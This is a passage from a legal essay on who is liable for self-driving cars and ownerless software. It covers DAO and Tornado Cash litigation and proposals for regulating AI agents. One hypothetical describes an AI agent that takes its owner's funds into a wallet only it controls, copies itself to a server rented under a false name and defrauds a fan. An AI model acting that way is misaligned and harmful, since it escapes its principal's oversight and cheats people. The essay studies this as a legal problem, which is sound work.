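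The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a separate rule for a person who is in a position to take over while the car drives itself, known as the "user-in-charge". That person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, so they are not guilty if the car ignores the crossing patrol. For other purposes the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity does not cover "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so someone too drunk to drive cannot avoid the drink-driving laws by switching on the self-driving feature.

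The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user does not do so in time. If the user keeps watching a film and the car then passes the patrol, the user can be prosecuted, unless the car failed to meet the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Users also remain liable for unpaid tolls and bad parking. These rules are fairer to users than the Texas rule is to the family with the self-driving car, because users are not liable for the part of driving they have handed over.

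### Where a deeming provision has to end

A legislature can deem almost anything to be a driver, but only a person can pay a fine or be punished by losing a permit. If Texas had enacted only its first clause, the software would owe the $500 for passing the school bus, with no means of paying it. The 2017 law also considered the software "to be licensed", which made it lawful to run the car without a licensed human, but suspending that licence would have punished nobody. Under the second clause, the ticket goes to an owner or a company instead.

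Another part of the Texas statute is less precise. It assigns the ordinary duties after a collision, which include stopping and helping the injured, to the vehicle itself, somebody acting on its behalf, or any human driver. If an empty taxi hits a cyclist and nobody calls an ambulance, the statute does not specify which person should have called.

The person held liable also needs enough money to pay. A taxi company could put each car in a separate subsidiary with no other assets. An injured cyclist who won a judgment against that subsidiary would then collect little. California guards against this by requiring manufacturers to prove they can pay judgments of up to $5 million, and Texas requires liability coverage for the vehicle.

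Even a well-drafted provision may not cover serious crimes. Treating a company as the driver attributes the car's movements to it, but does not show that anybody was reckless. If the taxi kills the cyclist, Texas can issue a traffic citation, but a manslaughter conviction still requires proof that a person was reckless. The UK Act partly avoids this difficulty by making it a crime in some cases to provide false safety information that leads to death or serious injury. That offence concerns what people did before the journey, which a court can examine in the usual way.

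### Why cars are easier than general-purpose agents

A police officer can identify the company behind a driverless taxi from its number plate, without knowing anything about its software. When the café's AI agent crashed the wholesaler's website, the wholesaler saw a flood of requests, possibly from a rented server. A deeming provision that made the agent's user responsible would help only if the wholesaler could identify the café.

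The taxi company also needed a permit to operate, so the state could set conditions and later tighten them. Nobody needs a permit to run a shopping agent. Even if a state introduced one, people could download a model and run it without applying, and they would be much harder to spot than an unlicensed taxi. Compulsory insurance gives an injured cyclist a source of money before anyone has settled whether the software, the sensors or the maintenance was at fault. The wholesaler has no equivalent unless the café has bought suitable cover.

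Legislatures could copy parts of this system where an agent does one regulated job. A broker that lets an agent place orders on an exchange, for example, already has a registration that a regulator could revoke. It would be much harder to license an assistant that trades shares, books hotels and answers e-mail, because a regulator would first have to decide which of those activities the permit covered.

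## Ooki DAO, Tornado Cash and software with no owner to sue

A driverless taxi can be traced to a company through its number plate, but the creators of some financial software arranged for no company to run it. Regulators, investors and users have been in court over such software since 2022, and their cases are the best available guide to how courts would treat an AI agent with no owner.

The software consists of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that a network of independent computers maintains. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains that a smart contract carries out set tasks, such as transferring cryptocurrency, when a user prompts it. Somebody manages a mutable contract and can change it, but nobody, including the author, can change or remove an immutable one.

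A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts in place of a company's usual structure. It issues tokens instead of shares, and token holders vote on proposals instead of electing a board. The word "autonomous" is a little misleading because people still make many of the decisions.

### How Ooki DAO became a "person"

The company bZeroX ran a platform where customers could make leveraged cryptocurrency trades, meaning trades larger than the money they put in. It had not registered with the CFTC, the futures regulator. In 2021 its founders handed the platform to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, which kept running it and collecting fees. The CFTC argued that the founders had designed this structure to be "enforcement proof", according to Cal Corporate Law's *Judge Orrick Rules A Decentralized Autonomous Organization May Be Sued*. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX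 and the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO separately.

Ooki DAO had no office or officer to receive the lawsuit, so the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. Two venture capital firms and two crypto advocacy groups objected. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that Judge William Orrick reconsidered after learning that the CFTC knew of token holders who lived and did business in the United States. He made the agency serve two of them as well, then ruled that it had properly notified the DAO.

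California law defines an unincorporated association as a group of "two or more persons joined by mutual consent" for a common purpose. The CFTC argued that token holders join the group by voting their tokens, as quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Judge Orrick accepted that Ooki DAO was an association that could be sued. He left open at that stage whether the Commodity Exchange Act applied to it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022).

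In June 2023, a federal judge in the Northern District of California decided that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that the Act imposes liability on any "person" and defines the word to include associations. The judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) required the DAO to pay $643,542, stop trading permanently and take down its website. It also ordered any American web host or domain registrar notified of the judgment to remove the pages.

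The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting", but nobody had appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Judge Orrick therefore took the CFTC's factual allegations as true, and no opponent tested the argument about voting. That argument awkwardly makes a holder who votes against an illegal product a member of the association that sells it, while exempting holders who never vote. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented from bringing the case partly because she thought it would discourage people from taking part in governance.

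Ooki DAO met the definition of "person" because human beings had joined together. They used the smart contracts to do business, and the court did not treat that software as a person.

### The investors behind Lido

People who help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain must put up at least 32 ether as collateral, which was worth more than $99,000 in November 2024. Lido DAO pools smaller amounts from its users, puts them up as collateral and keeps 5 per cent of the rewards, or about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued because Lido had not registered them as securities.

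In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) describes how hard it was to find a defendant. One of the three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that held Lido's tokens, arguing that they were partners in the business.

A company called Dolphin CL appeared in the case to argue that Lido was only autonomous software, which nobody could sue. Judge Chhabria rejected this because, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and its token holders voted on decisions. Dolphin replied that the votes were just polls, and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. The judge called the second point circular. He added that even if anybody could run a copy of the software, Samuels was suing the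 organisation that operated this copy.

Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a for-profit business as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". The defendants objected that a new partner normally needs every existing partner's consent, but anyone can buy Lido's tokens. Judge Chhabria answered that partners can change that rule by agreement, and that the founders had presumably done so when they set Lido up this way.

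The consequences for investors are more serious than in *Ooki DAO*, because each general partner is normally liable for all of a partnership's debts. Under Samuels's theory, only holders who could "meaningfully participate" in running the business were partners. Andreessen Horowitz had paid $70 million for tokens and announced that it would take part in governance, so the court kept it in the case, along with Paradigm and Dragonfly. The court dismissed Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little beyond its purchase of tokens.

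The court made this ruling early in the case and assumed that Samuels's allegations were true, so the firms could still show that they were not partners. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* notes that another federal court in California had already allowed a similar claim against bZx DAO in 2023.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Eight days after the Lido ruling, the Fifth Circuit decided a case in which the government had tried to sanction software itself. The software, Tornado Cash, is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user might deposit 100 ether into a pool, receive a secret key, and later use the key to withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits.

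Tornado Cash's developers could originally change its pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that control through what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", which had more than 1,100 participants and made at least twenty smart contracts immutable.

North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put it on the sanctions list. This made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash when donating to Ukraine so that Russian hackers would not target him.

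The main sanctions statute lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for a unanimous panel, held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must be able to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the immutable Tornado Cash pools, which kept working after OFAC listed them and which the North Korean hackers could still use.

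Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The panel found that the pools were neither. A contract needs two parties, and a user of an immutable pool has no counterparty. A service involves human effort, and the pools were closer to a tool for providing one. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer on its owner's behalf. Judge Willett rejected the comparison because the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, while nobody can shut down an immutable pool.

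Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. OFAC (2025) unblocked the entity's property but kept one individual's blocked. Treasury said it had acted at its discretion and did not concede that the court had forced it to, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The users suspected that Treasury wanted to avoid a final judgment so that it could list Tornado Cash again. In April the trial court ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred Treasury from enforcing it.

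### Why the courts found people in California and nothing in Texas

The courts in *Van Loon* and the two California cases were deciding different legal questions, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. Commodities and securities laws hold a "person" liable for conduct, so the California judges looked for people and found voters, founders and investors. The sanctions law lets Treasury freeze a person's property. Treasury had already named a person, the Tornado Cash organisation, and the appeal was about whether the pools could be anyone's property. The trial judge had agreed that the organisation was an entity Treasury could sanction, and the Fifth Circuit took no position on that.

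Control also differed between the cases. Lido's token holders chose who verified transactions, and Ooki DAO's could vote on how the platform ran. Tornado Cash's token holders could not vote to change the pools, and the panel found that the pools paid them nothing. Some of Tornado Cash's other smart contracts were still mutable, and the panel accepted that someone could own such software.

The ruling gives developers an incentive to give up control of their software, which is uncomfortable when the software is useful to criminals. Judge Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left them to Congress. Developers who give up control can still be prosecuted for what they did themselves. American prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's developers with money laundering, and the Dutch authorities arrested a third.

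### An AI agent with its own wallet

Suppose a man starts an AI agent to resell concert tickets, gives it $2,000 in cryptocurrency, and then forgets about it. The agent moves the money to a new wallet that only it has the key to. It rents a server for $60 a month under an invented name, copies itself there, and keeps trading. A year later it charges a fan $400 for two tickets that do not exist.

Nobody has documented an agent like this, as Lopez (2026) says in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, but he argues that nothing in current technology prevents one. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute and has a stake in people taking the possibility seriously, but agents can already hold cryptocurrency and rent servers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models could copy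 themselves without access to a data centre.

The fan cannot use the reasoning in *Ooki DAO* or *Lido*, because an association and a partnership both need at least two persons, and here there is only one man and a program. The man is still a person, so if the fan could find him, she could argue that the sale was his because he had set the agent up to sell tickets. In California, AB 316 would stop him from blaming the agent's autonomy. "Ownerless" will usually mean that nobody can identify the person who started the agent, or that this person has died or lost control of it.

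*Van Loon* would be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the agent runs on a hosting company's computer and the company can unplug it. A large AI model needs far more computing power than a blockchain offers, so its developers could not easily make it immutable, as Tornado Cash's pools are. The hosting company may also have payment records that lead to the man.

Courts can already switch off software whose operator is unknown. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and a federal judge ordered 277 internet domains that controlled it to be suspended. The order to web hosts in *Ooki DAO* worked similarly. Neither court needed to decide whether software can be a defendant. An agent with copies in several countries would be harder to stop, particularly if some were on hijacked home computers.

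The fan may still struggle to recover the $400. Software cannot own anything, so the money in the wallet probably belongs legally to the man or to the customers whom the agent cheated, but a court order cannot move cryptocurrency without the key. The fan's best hope is that the agent tries to convert the money into dollars at an exchange, because a court can order the exchange to freeze it. The hosting company is easy to find, but it sold server time to a paying customer and has no obvious duty to refund the tickets.

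Sanctions against such an agent might fail for a reason the court did not address in *Van Loon*. If the agent laundered money, Treasury could show that the agent's wallet was property, because people can own cryptocurrency. But Treasury would also have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest in that property, which is difficult when nobody knows who started the agent.

### Giving the agent a company

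Several scholars want to put the agent inside a legal entity so that plaintiffs have someone to sue. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American law may already allow this. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then resigns. The company then has no members but can still own property, make contracts and be sued. Many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so the plan depends on whether the founder's agreement can override that rule.

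Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, according to Brensing (2026) in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*. Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to report their real owners have partly met this concern. These laws now do much less in the United States, because the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from them in March 2025. Brensing would instead place each AI-run company under a holding company that people control, which is safer but helps only with agents whose owners are willing to be found.

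Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors deal with agents that have no owner. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they borrow from how medieval English forest law sorted dogs and wolves. An agent with an owner would wear a "digital collar" identifying the person responsible for it. An agent without an owner could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They believe ownerless agents might do this voluntarily to get access.

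Under this scheme, the ticket agent would have had to buy insurance before it could trade, and the insurer would pay the fan. The scheme's weak point is that an agent has a reason to incorporate only if it cannot get online otherwise, and it would need just one hosting company, anywhere in the world, that did not check whether it was incorporated. The agents most likely to cheat people would also have the most to gain from finding one.

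Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has a more basic objection to giving AI entities limited liability, set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). The entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business into many. Suppose a business with $500,000 causes $200,000 of harm. The victim can collect the full $200,000. If the owner had split the business into 100 companies with $5,000 each, the victim could normally collect only $5,000, from the company responsible, and the other 99 would keep their $495,000.

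Insurance helps less than usual here, because many of these companies would run on the same AI model. An insurer relies on most of its customers not having accidents at the same time, but one defect in a shared model could affect all 100 companies in the same week. Capital rules may not cover this risk either. The standard Zucca takes from insurance regulation requires enough money to survive 99.5 per cent of cases, so companies have little reason to prevent a rarer shared failure.

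Zucca would combine the liabilities of all entities under common control and make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models. Combining liabilities does not help with a truly ownerless agent, because nobody controls it. Developer liability could work, since the model's developer may be identifiable even when the person who started the agent is not. The fan would still have to prove that a defect in the model, rather than the man's instructions, produced the fake tickets.

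### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) starts from the idea that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law. Lawbreaking by an AI is hard to define at present because the law places duties on persons, and telling an AI to follow it is "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'".

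A simpler solution, similar to the wording of the California and New York laws on advanced models, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe accepts that this is convenient but expects it to work less well as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It also cannot work for a new law that applies only to AI, because no human could break it.

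Giving AI agents real legal duties would also have helped the customer who slipped in the unsalted car park. If an agent had a duty of care, breaching it would be a tort, and courts could then hold the company using the agent vicariously liable.

It would do much less for the fan with the fake tickets, because putting a legal duty on the agent does not give it money to pay compensation. The agent would have broken the law in its own right, which might make it easier to justify an order shutting it down. Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents already either comply with the law or violate it in practice, whatever their legal status. The main question for an ownerless agent is what anyone can do after a violation.

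### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry in which each agent is a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. The registry is meant to ensure that every agent has an owner on record, which avoids the question of personhood. Organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems, and revoking an agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch.

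If ticket sites and payment companies had followed this rule, the man would have had to register before his agent could sell anything, and the fan could have looked him up. The rule also puts the burden on businesses that are easy to regulate. Lopez reports that the Linux Foundation launched a technical project in November 2026 to identify the people behind AI agents, much as the domain name system helps identify who runs a website.

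A registration proves only that somebody signed up. The man could use a stolen identity, or pay a stranger $50 to register the agent, as criminals now pay people to open bank accounts. A registered owner might die or go bankrupt, so registration would protect customers better if it also required insurance. Cryptocurrency also lets an agent and a willing customer trade without going through a bank or shop that could check the register.

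### The states that have ruled out AI personhood

Idaho passed a law in 2022 providing that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024.

These laws are useful when an AI agent has an owner, because they stop the owner from blaming the agent as a separate legal person. An ownerless agent has nobody to make that argument. If the fan lives in Boise, Idaho's law prevents her from suing the agent itself, but a judgment against software with a hidden wallet would have been worth very little to her anyway. She can still sue the man as an unnamed defendant and ask a court to freeze the money at an exchange, because neither step treats the agent as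 a person.

The laws would affect the reform proposals more. In North Dakota, a duty that applies to every "person" cannot apply to an AI agent, so O'Keefe's approach would need a statute that imposed duties on AI agents by name. In Utah, a state office that let an agent incorporate in its own right, as Boddy and his co-authors suggest, would probably be recognising it as a person. The legislature could still make an exception.

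Bayern's company might fall outside all three laws, because the legal person would be the LLC, and the software would only make its decisions. States also generally recognise companies formed in other states. If a founder set up a memberless LLC in another state where it could validly exist, an Idaho court might have to treat it as a person, even though the software running it could not be one.
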